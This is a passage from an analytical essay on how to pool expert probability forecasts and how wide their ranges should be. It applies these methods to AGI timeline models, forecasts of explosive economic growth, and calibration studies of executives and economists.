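Extremizing moves the pooled probability away from 50%, sometimes beyond every individual forecast. With an exponent of 1.73, forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to 0.3%. This can be correct if the forecasters have separate evidence that AGI is unlikely.

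### Averaging dates instead of probabilities

Quantile averaging averages dates or amounts instead of probabilities. If Qᵢ(u) is the year by which forecaster i gives AGI a probability of u, the pooled year is (Q₁(u) + … + Qₙ(u))/n. The rule is popular because an analyst can apply it to a few quantiles without fitting any curves.

Quantile averaging can also produce a range that nobody believes. Cooke and colleagues imagine two experts whose 90% ranges run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps neither. If one forecaster expects AGI between 2027 and 2031 and another between 2060 and 2080, quantile averaging gives about 2044 to 2056.

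Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains why this happens. The variance of a linear pool equals the forecasters' average variance plus the variance of their means, so the pool widens as their means move farther apart. The variance of a quantile average never exceeds the forecasters' average variance, and it doesn't change when their means move farther apart.

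Suppose two forecasters have bell curves for the arrival of AGI, each with a standard deviation of five years, the first centred on 2035 and the second on 2055. The linear pool and the quantile average of these forecasts are both centred on 2045. The linear pool has a standard deviation of 11 years and gives a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2030. The quantile average has a standard deviation of five years and gives a 0.13% chance, even though the first forecaster gives 16%.

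Very late dates cause a different problem. If even one panelist has no 90% date because they doubt that AGI will ever arrive, the panel has no average. Even among finite answers, Adamczewski found that a few extremely late dates would dominate any average of the survey's dates, and that the median was the only workable way to pool them. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that errors in experts' single-number forecasts seem to have very fat tails, in which case their average may never stabilise, however many experts are added.

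Quantile averaging is useful for filling gaps between distributions for different quantities. Cooke describes experts who estimate how widely a pollutant will spread at 10 and 20 kilometres from its source. Averaging the quantiles gives a sensible distribution for 15 kilometres, while a linear pool could be wider than the distribution for 20 kilometres. An analyst could use the same method to estimate AI revenue in 2035 from one forecaster's distributions for 2030 and 2040.

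### Mean and median in the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts used the linear pool for its published timelines. Adamczewski proposed taking the median instead and merging the answers about HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) with equal weight. The table shows when each version reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance.

| Pooled forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
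| HLMI, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

The median version has the narrowest spread of the three. Merging two sets of answers that disagree so much should have widened the spread, so using the median must have removed a lot of uncertainty. The median version also uses the flexible curves, but they made little difference. For each of the six milestones that Adamczewski compared, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it, so it had less probability in both tails.

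One large group of respondents gives FAOL almost no chance of having happened by 2080 or 2100, and another considers it nearly certain. At later dates, more respondents fall in the group that considers it nearly certain, so the mean rises gradually, but the median jumps once that group has a majority. A reader of the median curve would think the panel was fairly confident, although its members hold opposite views.

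Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether dates or probabilities are pooled. A more useful proposal is to display the range of individual forecasts. Earlier graphs had a narrow band around the pooled curve, which showed only the sampling error in the average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 1% to 60%.

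### When a minority expects extreme outcomes

The choice of pooling rule matters most for forecasts of how large something will be, where some people expect fat tails. Suppose two forecasters estimate the damage from the worst AI-enabled cyberattack of the next decade, and both are sure it will be at least $1 billion. One gives a probability of x^−1.5 that the damage exceeds x billion dollars, and the other gives x^−3. The first forecast has the fatter tail because its probability falls more slowly as x grows.

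With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.5x^−1.5 + 0.5x^−3. For large x the second term is negligible, which leaves 0.5x^−1.5. The pool keeps the exponent of the fatter-tailed forecast and multiplies that forecast's tail probability by its weight.

Geometric pooling of whole distributions takes the geometric mean of the probability densities at each point, then rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. Here the densities are 1.5x^−2.5 and 3x^−4, so the pooled density is proportional to x^−3.25. Integrating it beyond x gives a pooled tail of x^−2.25, with an exponent halfway between the two forecasters' tail exponents of −1.5 and −3.

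Quantile averaging takes the amounts of damage that the forecasters each give the same chance t of being exceeded, and averages them. The amount is t^(−2/3) for the first forecaster and t^(−1/3) for the second. When t is small, the first is much larger, so the average is about 0.5t^(−2/3). Setting this equal to x and solving for t gives 0.5^1.5 × x^−1.5, or about 0.35x^−1.5. If the first forecaster has weight w, quantile averaging keeps the fat tail's exponent but shrinks its coefficient from w to w^1.5.

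The next table gives the pooled chance of damage above $100 billion, first for these two people and then for a panel of ten in which one forecast has the fat tail and nine have the thin one.

| Rule | One of two expects a fat tail | One of ten expects a fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.050% | 0.010% |
| Quantile averaging | 0.039% | 0.005% |
| Averaging log densities | 0.0032% | 0.0002% |
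| Median | 0.050% | 0.0001% |

The lone forecaster on the panel of ten gives damage above $100 billion a 0.1% chance, and the others give it 0.0001%. The linear pool gives about a tenth of the lone forecaster's figure. Averaging log densities nearly eliminates that forecaster's influence, and taking the median eliminates it. The pooling rule can also change the kind of risk an insurer thinks it faces, because a tail with an exponent of 2 or less has infinite variance. If one of two forecasters has such a tail, the variance is infinite under the linear pool but can be finite if the insurer averages their log densities.

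The linear pool preserves minority views, but this is also its main weakness, because one careless forecaster can determine the whole far tail. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, show 26 teams' forecasts of weekly Covid deaths in the United States. All but one of the distributions lay below 100,000 deaths, and the last stretched into the millions. The researchers suspect that software faults, recording errors or wrong assumptions caused such outliers. A linear pool of these forecasts would take its far tail entirely from that one team.

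The organiser probably can't tell from scores whether a forecaster who alone expects extreme outcomes is careless or perceptive, since Brehmer and Strokorb proved that proper scores can't reliably distinguish far tails. The organiser has to ask for the forecaster's reasons and check that the forecast isn't a slip.

### Is disagreement uncertainty or information?

Supporters of the linear pool take disagreement as a sign that nobody knows which view is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes the clearest case for it, in which one expert has used all the available evidence well, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is which. The right probability is then the plain average. Forecasts of AGI are often like this, because experts tend to disagree about which model of progress to believe. For example, one may expect AI research to automate itself while another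 expects a shortage of computing power, and they can't easily both be right.

The essay also points out that pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose three experts divide the probability between AGI before 2040, between 2040 and 2070, and later or never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The pooled probability of each period is about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. An analyst can scale the figures to sum to 100%, but then the pooled chance of AGI before 2040 depends on how many other periods the question includes.

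A commenter on the essay gave a case where averaging probabilities is absurd. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning and the tenth says one in ten, so the average is about one in 100. Another commenter changed the story so that the tenth person is right. Nine people estimate from general principles that someone is very unlikely to catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence, but the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. The numbers are the same in both stories, so no formula that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both.

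People who prefer sharper forecasts see disagreement as a sign that forecasters have different pieces of information. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two experts find independent evidence that moves each of them to 25%. Each expert's evidence is worth three to one against the event. Their combined evidence is worth nine to one, so the right probability is 10%, lower than either expert's forecast.

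In 2014, Satopää and colleagues tested pooling rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical questions by about 1,300 people. The extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, and the geometric mean without extremizing still beat the linear pool and the median. *Extremizing with the logistic model* derives the extremizing correction from the assumption that each forecaster's log odds reflect, on average, only a fraction of the available evidence. Dividing the average log odds by that fraction corrects for the missing evidence. If the fraction is 0.58, this is the same as raising the pooled odds to an exponent of about 1.73, which is close to the exponent Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived for large groups.

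Forecasts on Metaculus provide similar evidence. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, the average log loss was 0.370 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.381 for the median and 0.392 for the linear pool. Extremizing with Neyman and Roughgarden's exponent lowered the log loss to 0.351, but in an earlier test on 847 of the questions, an exponent of 2.5 raised it. Weighting by recency mattered more than the choice among the simple rules, since the linear pool with these weights did better than the geometric mean without them.

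These results are weak evidence about a 1% tail, because ordinary errors on more evenly balanced questions make up most of the average score. Extremizing is also particularly risky for rare events because it requires a starting point. The usual formula moves forecasts away from 50%, as though forecasters with no evidence would say 50%. If every member of a panel gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance, the usual formula with an exponent of 1.73 lowers this to 0.6%. But if everyone started from 1% and found separate reasons to go higher, the same correction should move the forecast away from 1%, to 15%. Nobody knows the right starting point for AGI, and the two answers differ by a factor of about 25.

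Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default but uses the linear pool for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. That exception applies to much of the disagreement about AGI. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same benchmark results, so their forecasts probably differ more because of their assumptions than because of private evidence.

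### Which rule gives the right width

The same dispute arises over whole distributions. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, favour quantile averaging, which has the same mean as the linear pool but always a lower variance. They tested both rules on professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, and quantile averaging did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident.

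Cooke analyzed the 49 studies that used the classical model and reached the opposite conclusion. At the 5% level, quantile averages failed a test of statistical accuracy in 28 studies, and equally weighted linear pools failed in two. In a study of Mexican oil, the linear pool scored 0.88 on statistical accuracy and the quantile average scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Cooke and colleagues also found that the linear pool's medians were 29% closer to the truth than the averages of the experts' medians.

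For Covid forecasts, Yu and colleagues found that the linear pool's 95% ranges averaged 706 deaths wide, compared with 377 for quantile averaging. The linear pool was less well calibrated at most probability levels. Quantile averaging was more accurate in the upper tail, but the linear pool did better between about the 40% and 80% quantiles. A rule that shifted gradually from one method to the other along the distribution improved on the linear pool's score by about 4%, but it needed dozens of weeks of past outcomes to estimate where to shift.

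These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the error that experts share from each expert's own error. Suppose a large panel's best guesses vary around their average with a standard deviation of six years, and the error of that average has a standard deviation of eight years. An individual's error then has a standard deviation of ten years, because 6² + 8² = 10². Pooling cancels the individual errors but not the shared one, so the ideal pooled forecast has a standard deviation of eight years. The table assumes bell curves and compares calibrated experts with experts whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time.

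| Experts | Standard deviation each expert states | Linear pool | Quantile average | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10 years | 11.7 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| Overprecise | 4.1 years | 7.3 years | 4.1 years | 8 years |

If the experts are calibrated, the linear pool and the quantile average both produce forecasts that are too wide, and sharpening them is justified. If the experts are as overprecise as people in laboratory experiments, the linear pool comes close to the ideal and the quantile average is only about half as wide as it should be. Most of the experts in Cooke's studies were overprecise, which would explain why the linear pool did so well there.

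An organiser can check which case applies by comparing the group's typical miss on resolved questions with the spread of each pooled forecast. This check isn't possible for AGI dates, but AI forecasters are probably overprecise, and they share much of their error, since most of them underestimated recent progress. The linear pool therefore seems the better default for AGI tails, as long as someone has checked the outliers.

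### Widening ranges after the fact

An analyst with a record of past forecasts can also correct the width of a forecaster's 90% range directly. For each resolved question, the analyst divides the distance from the median to the truth by the distance from the median to the range's limit on that side. A ratio above 1 means the truth fell outside the range. The analyst then widens the next 90% range by a factor equal to the ratio that 90% of past cases fall below.

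The number of resolved questions limits how far into the tail this method works. If the next question is of the same kind as n earlier ones, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of producing a larger ratio than any of them. With 19 resolved questions, an analyst can justify a 95% range by using the largest past ratio. A 99% range requires 99 questions, and more if their outcomes share causes, as outcomes in AI often do.

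Widening a forecast's range, like drawing a curve, works better on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is ten years away and their range runs from four years to 25. Doubling the distances from the median in calendar years gives a range that starts two years ago and ends 40 years from now, while doubling them on a logarithmic scale gives a range of 1.6 to 62.5 years from now. If nearly all past misses came from underestimating progress, the analyst should also calculate separate widening factors for the early and late sides. Neither adjustment changes the probability that AGI never arrives, which needs its own correction.

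The order of the steps matters when an analyst both widens and pools. If the analyst widens each expert's range until that expert is calibrated and then takes the linear pool, the result has a standard deviation of 11.7 years when it should be eight (first row of the previous table). It is safer to pool first and then widen or narrow the result according to the pool's own track record.

### Pooling ranges without curves

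Sometimes an organiser has only a lower and an upper limit from each person. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (Park and Budescu, 2015) compares several ways to combine such ranges. To see how these methods differ, suppose eight experts give 90% ranges for the year AGI arrives. Their lower limits are 2027, 2028, 2028, 2030, 2030, 2033, 2035 and 2040, and their upper limits are 2034, 2036, 2040, 2046, 2050, 2060, 2080 and 2100.

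| Rule | How it sets the limits | Pooled range |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Median of the lower limits and median of the upper limits | 2030–2048 |
| Averaging | Mean of the lower limits and mean of the upper limits | 2031–2056 |
| Quartiles | Lower quartile of the lower limits and upper quartile of the upper limits | 2028–2070 |
| Enveloping | Lowest lower limit and highest upper limit | 2027–2100 |

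Park and Budescu introduced the quartile rule and tested it on data from earlier experiments. In one experiment, 95 bank traders and finance students gave 90% ranges that contained the truth only 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. Averaging the limits or taking their medians raised these hit rates only modestly, however large the group. Enveloping raised them to nearly 100% in large groups, but the ranges were too wide to be useful. The quartile rule did much better than averaging, and groups of four were enough to get most of its benefit.

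In a second set of data, 25 students gave 80% ranges for quantities such as car prices and film earnings. With groups of eight, the quartile rule had a hit rate of 81.5%. The hit rate for the averaging and median rules never exceeded 65%.

No theory implies that the quartile rule's hit rate will match the requested level. The rule works when individual ranges are too narrow by about the amount that it widens them. Park and Budescu show this with a third data set, in which business students forecast share prices and their 90% ranges already contained the truth 82% of the time. There the quartile rule overshot 90% with groups of four or more, and the median rule was the most accurate. Without seed questions or some other measure of how overprecise a panel is, an organiser can't know in advance which of these rules to use.

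## Quantitative models of AI timelines and economic growth

In surveys and panels, people estimate the date of transformative AI directly. Modellers break the question into parts, such as how fast computing power grows and how much of it an AI system needs, and use a computer to combine them. People still choose many of the inputs and all of the equations, although the result can look more objective than a survey.

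### How a simulation produces tails

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a model simple enough to work through by hand. It forecasts when the automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The inputs are the current uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI), the time the gain (uplift minus 1) takes to double, and the uplift an automated coder would provide. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an automated coder uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival around May 2028.

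The inputs are uncertain. A study by the evaluation organisation METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Using an uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date to about April 2030, and using 4 moves it to September 2027.

A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for uncertainty about a model's inputs by giving each one a probability distribution. The computer draws a value for every input, calculates an arrival date for transformative AI, and repeats the process. If 800 of 10,000 runs produce a date before 2028, the forecast is an 8% chance of arrival before 2028.

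The tails depend mostly on how often several inputs are extreme in the same direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of doublings and the length of each doubling have lognormal distributions, with 90% ranges from half to twice Kokotajlo's figures. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the answer is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the inputs and ρ is their correlation.

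| Correlation | 90% range for the wait | Arrival within 6 months | Arrival after more than 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 57 months | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 6 to 71 months | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 5 to 85 months | 6.7% | 10.9% |

A correlation of 0.5 leaves the median at 21 months but more than doubles the early tail and nearly doubles the late one. A positive correlation is plausible because if coding is harder to automate than it looks, more doublings probably remain and each probably takes longer.

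Input ranges that are too narrow can cause even larger errors. If the modeller's 90% ranges would contain the truth only half the time, each should be 2.44 times as wide on the logarithmic scale, and so should the range for the answer. The range in the first row would then run from two months to 19 years.

The equations are a further source of error. Every run uses the same ones, so a million runs give a smoother curve than 10,000 but still don't show how the results would change under different equations.

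### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra dealt with this last problem by combining several hypotheses. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), which Cotra wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses biology to estimate how much computation training transformative AI would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra then projected trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending to estimate when a developer could afford that much.

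| Hypothesis about the computation needed | Weight |
|---|---|
| As much as a human brain performs from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Enough to train a network comparable to the brain, with quick feedback on each task | 20% |
| The same, with slower feedback | 30% |
| The same, with very slow feedback | 15% |
| Enough to train a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
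| As much as animal nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution | 10% |
| None of these | 10% |

Before adjustments, the first hypothesis implies about 10²⁴ operations and the evolutionary one about 10⁴¹. If the computation that developers could effectively afford grew tenfold every three years, going from the first figure to the second would take 51 years. A modeller who had used only one hypothesis would have published a much narrower forecast.

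Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was 2050. Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that none of the hypotheses about how much computation AI needs was right. This capped the cumulative probability at 90%, so the full 10% went to very late arrival or no arrival. Without the reserve, the chance of transformative AI by 2050 would have been 56% instead of 50%. But the hypotheses could also all be wrong because AI needs less computation than any of them implies, and the reserve added nothing to the probability of early arrival.

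In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised the probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. A revision this large doesn't prove that the first forecast was badly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated forecaster makes many forecasts of 15%, and a share s of them later rise to at least 35%. At least 35% of the events whose forecasts rose must happen, so 0.35s can't exceed 15%, and s can't exceed 43%. A calibrated forecaster could therefore make revisions as large as Cotra's fairly often.

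A more recent revision is harder to excuse. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast of the "time horizon" that AI would reach by the end of the year. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes about half the time. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

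A lognormal distribution fitted to the median and the upper figure gives about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. By the same reasoning as before, a calibrated forecaster's 1% should rise to 50% no more than 2% of the time. Cotra never stated that 1%, and may have intended a fatter tail. The measurements are also rough, since the new model's 95% confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours. Even so, the upper tail of the January forecast was probably too thin.

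### An equation that removes the late tail

The AI Futures Project published its first timelines model in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The model extended the time-horizon trend until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. titotal (2025) examined the model's assumptions and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. A June update fixed some of the problems, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

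*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that agrees with much of the critique, notes that many of the criticisms concern the assumption of superexponential growth. Under this assumption, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, rather than equally long as in exponential growth.

Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months. AI would then reach any time horizon within about four years, whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one month or a thousand years. Uncertainty about the required horizon hardly affects the late tail, because the assumed speedup already rules out late arrival dates.

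The team's defence is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the trend must eventually rise to infinity. This is a good argument about the curve's eventual shape, but a weaker one for assuming that doubling times are already getting shorter.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes important limitations and "a few outright errors", though the team rejected most of the criticisms. The team addressed problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, which moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The team argues that modelling combined with intuition is still better than intuition alone. The episode supports this in one respect, since critics could find the mistakes only because the team had published its equations.

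### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which replaced an earlier model in December 2025, has three stages. The first stage ends with an automated coder. Its inputs include the trend in time horizons, the horizon an automated coder would need, and the growth of computing power and research staff. In the second stage, AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. The third stage simulates how quickly AI improves once it does all of its own research.

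The new model's median for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the old one's. Using median inputs, the team attributed about three of those years to changes in how the model represents research. In the new model, AI assistance speeds up progress less, partly because the team fixed a bug and partly because ideas get harder to find, and experiments need computing power as well as staff. The other two years came from new estimates of the inputs. Under the new model, there was only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median.

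Median inputs can also hide what happens in the tails. In the median case, if better research taste were the only source of improvement, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. If the first took a year, ten would take 26 years. But in 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the old model, each took about 30% less time, so ten would take just over three years if the first took a year. The full model also includes growing computing power, which speeds up progress in both cases.

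The team's model includes correlations between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. About 17% of all simulations have a feedback loop at least as strong as the old model's, but the share rises to 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Multiplying the chance of arrival in 2027 by 17% would therefore understate the chance of a 2027 arrival followed by very fast progress by about half.

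Forecasters also adjusted the model's results by hand. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly because of possible model errors and data shortages, and put the 10th percentile in mid-2027. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened both tails, to a 9% chance of extreme change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. In both cases, judgement determined a large part of the tail. This was sensible, because the late dates come from extending for decades a trend that the team says it would never confidently extrapolate for 30 years.

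### What the revisions say about the earlier ranges

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to four. After seeing an impressive new model, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon (the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time) required for an automated coder from three years to one. That second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, assuming a steady exponential trend with four-month doublings. The requirement is a judgement, so new data can change a forecast by changing what the forecaster considers sufficient.

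These changes were well within the December ranges. The August update moved the dates only slightly, but it added two ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. One extends the trend in coding uplift. The other estimates how much revenue the leading AI company would have when it built an automated coder, and when AI would be capable enough to earn that much. Both gave dates close to those from the time-horizon method, which made the team somewhat more confident.

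The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because more capable AI raises revenue, uplift and time horizons together, and the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting those inputs. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%, which nearly doubled the chance of arrival after 2034.

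In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was responsible for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive distribution.

If a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the outcome only half the time, an outcome in a 4% tail is about six times as likely as it would be if the forecaster were calibrated, assuming bell curves. Such an outcome is therefore evidence of overprecision, but two things weaken that evidence. A model like this produces many forecasts, and if ten of them were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one outcome landed in its upper 4% tail. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from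 1.3 to three times the historical one.

The dates themselves are less damning. A lognormal distribution fitted to Lifland's 10% and 50% dates from December gives an automated coder about a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By November the whole team thought that a superhuman AI researcher, the end of the model's second stage, would probably arrive in 2027. If a forecaster is calibrated, a 15% probability should later rise to 50% at most 30% of the time. The limit is lower in this case, because a superhuman researcher is harder to build than an automated coder. However, the forecasts since August assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and some of the earlier ones may not have assumed this.

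New evidence should usually narrow a forecast, but it can also widen one. Answering a reader's question, the AI Futures Project explained that a year of slow progress could make the forecasters less certain by spreading probability over more years in the late tail.

Other forecasters thought the November revision went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Going from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at almost everything may require data from other fields, which faster research can't produce by itself. If so, the model's forecast could be right for the second stage and much too early for the third.

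Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges the time-horizon input by comparing horizons projected from benchmarks with figures from real work inside AI companies. Naam found that the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months per doubling. If an automated coder needs a long horizon on real work, the time-horizon method could predict one nearly two years too early. The uplift method avoids this problem, but it relies on engineers' estimates of how much AI helps them.

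### From dates to growth

One timeline method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which ties it directly to economic growth. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach that level in 2038. The team gives the method some weight but admits that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

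Most economists' forecasts are far more modest. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for the United States is also modest, at 2.5% annual growth.

The institute's panel figures for 2050 under rapid AI progress are a median growth rate of 5% and a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. These two figures aren't enough to determine how likely the panel considered 30% growth, the threshold Tom Davidson used for "explosive growth" in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Three curves that fit both figures imply very different probabilities of growth that high.

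| Curve | Chance of at least 30% growth |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | less than one in 10 billion |
| Bell curve on a logarithmic scale | 0.05% |
| Power law | 0.8% |

Models that allow explosive growth usually assume that machines can replace workers. In a standard model with a capital share of one-third, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only 26%. If machines can do all the work, doubling them doubles output, and the economy can reinvest the extra output in more machines.

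Suppose a fully automated economy invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital (equipment and buildings) to wear each year. To grow by 30% a year, it has to add new capital worth 35% of the existing stock, so each dollar of capital must produce $1.40 of output a year. Today it produces roughly 33 cents. Explosive growth therefore requires both machines that can think and capital that quickly earns back its cost.

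Bottlenecks are the main economic objection to explosive growth. Suppose output requires every task in fixed proportions, and AI can do 90% of the work. If people move to the remaining 10%, output can rise at most tenfold. That increase would add less than 5% a year to growth if spread over 50 years, but 26% a year if spread over ten. A bottleneck therefore limits the total gain, but growth could still be very fast for a while before the economy reached the limit. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers such objections along with regulation. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

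A small disagreement about the probability of explosive growth has a large effect on a forecast's average. Suppose a forecast has only two possible growth rates, 2.5% and 30%. If the probability of 30% growth is one in 20, average growth is 3.9% (0.95 × 2.5% + 0.05 × 30%). If the probability is one in four, the average is 9.4%. The median is 2.5% in both cases.

Even the average growth rate in a forecast leaves out most of the effect of a small chance of very fast growth. Over 20 years, growth of 2.5% makes an economy 1.6 times as large, and growth of 30% makes it 190 times as large. With a one-in-20 chance of the faster rate and a 19-in-20 chance of the slower one, the economy's average final size is 11 times its starting size. The average growth rate is 3.9%, and steady growth at that rate would make the economy only 2.1 times as large.

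### When a single number misleads

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2022), Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo argue that nobody should forecast a fat-tailed quantity with a single number. They were writing about pandemics, where a few enormous events cause most of the deaths.

Suppose an AI-enabled cyberattack causes at least $1 billion in damage, and the chance that the damage exceeds $x billion is x^−1.1. The median is $1.9 billion and the average is $11 billion. A forecaster who gives the median understates the expected damage by 83%, but one who gives the average will be too high 93% of the time and will look like an alarmist until a rare disaster happens. A record of past attacks helps little, because its average depends on whether it includes a disaster.

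Philip Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2023) that improving probability estimates is compatible with preparing for extreme risks. The problem with averages doesn't arise for events with bounded outcomes. Whether damage exceeds $100 billion, for example, is a yes-or-no question, so no single outcome can dominate a forecaster's record. Asking about several thresholds can recover much of the distribution. A tail probability for AGI by 2030 is also a forecast of a yes-or-no event.

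The probability of passing a threshold doesn't show how far beyond it the damage might go. Suppose two forecasters both give damage above $100 billion a 1% chance, but one expects a power-law tail with an exponent of 1.1 and the other an exponent of 3. Their average damage in those cases is $1.1 trillion and $150 billion. An insurer can make this disagreement matter much less by capping its payout at $200 billion, which brings the average payouts to $167 billion and $138 billion. A government that has to cover the remaining losses has no such cap, so it still needs to know which forecaster is right about the tail.

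## Forecasts that have come due

In laboratory studies, people's 90% ranges contain the true value about half the time. Nobody can score forecasts of AGI this way yet, but many shorter-term forecasts have resolved, including some about AI. They show whether professionals do better on questions in their own field.

### Professionals outside AI

Finance executives do no better. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed more than 13,300 forecasts that executives made over a decade, each predicting the American stock market's return over the following year. Executives gave a low and a high return, judging that the market had a one-in-ten chance of falling below the first and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the second. These 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, the ranges needed to be 2.7 times as wide to contain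 it 80% of the time.

The 36% is a rough figure. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same number, so the 13,300 forecasts cover only about ten separate years of returns, one of which included the crash of 2008. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros et al., 2020) followed individual executives and found that they widened their ranges after a miss, but not by enough to become well calibrated.

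Economists have a similar record even when they assign probabilities to preset ranges, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks them to do for growth and inflation in its Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Campbell and Moore, 2024) found that the economists were on average 53% confident in forecasts that proved right 23% of the time. The wish to give an informative range can't easily explain this, because the economists didn't choose the ranges.

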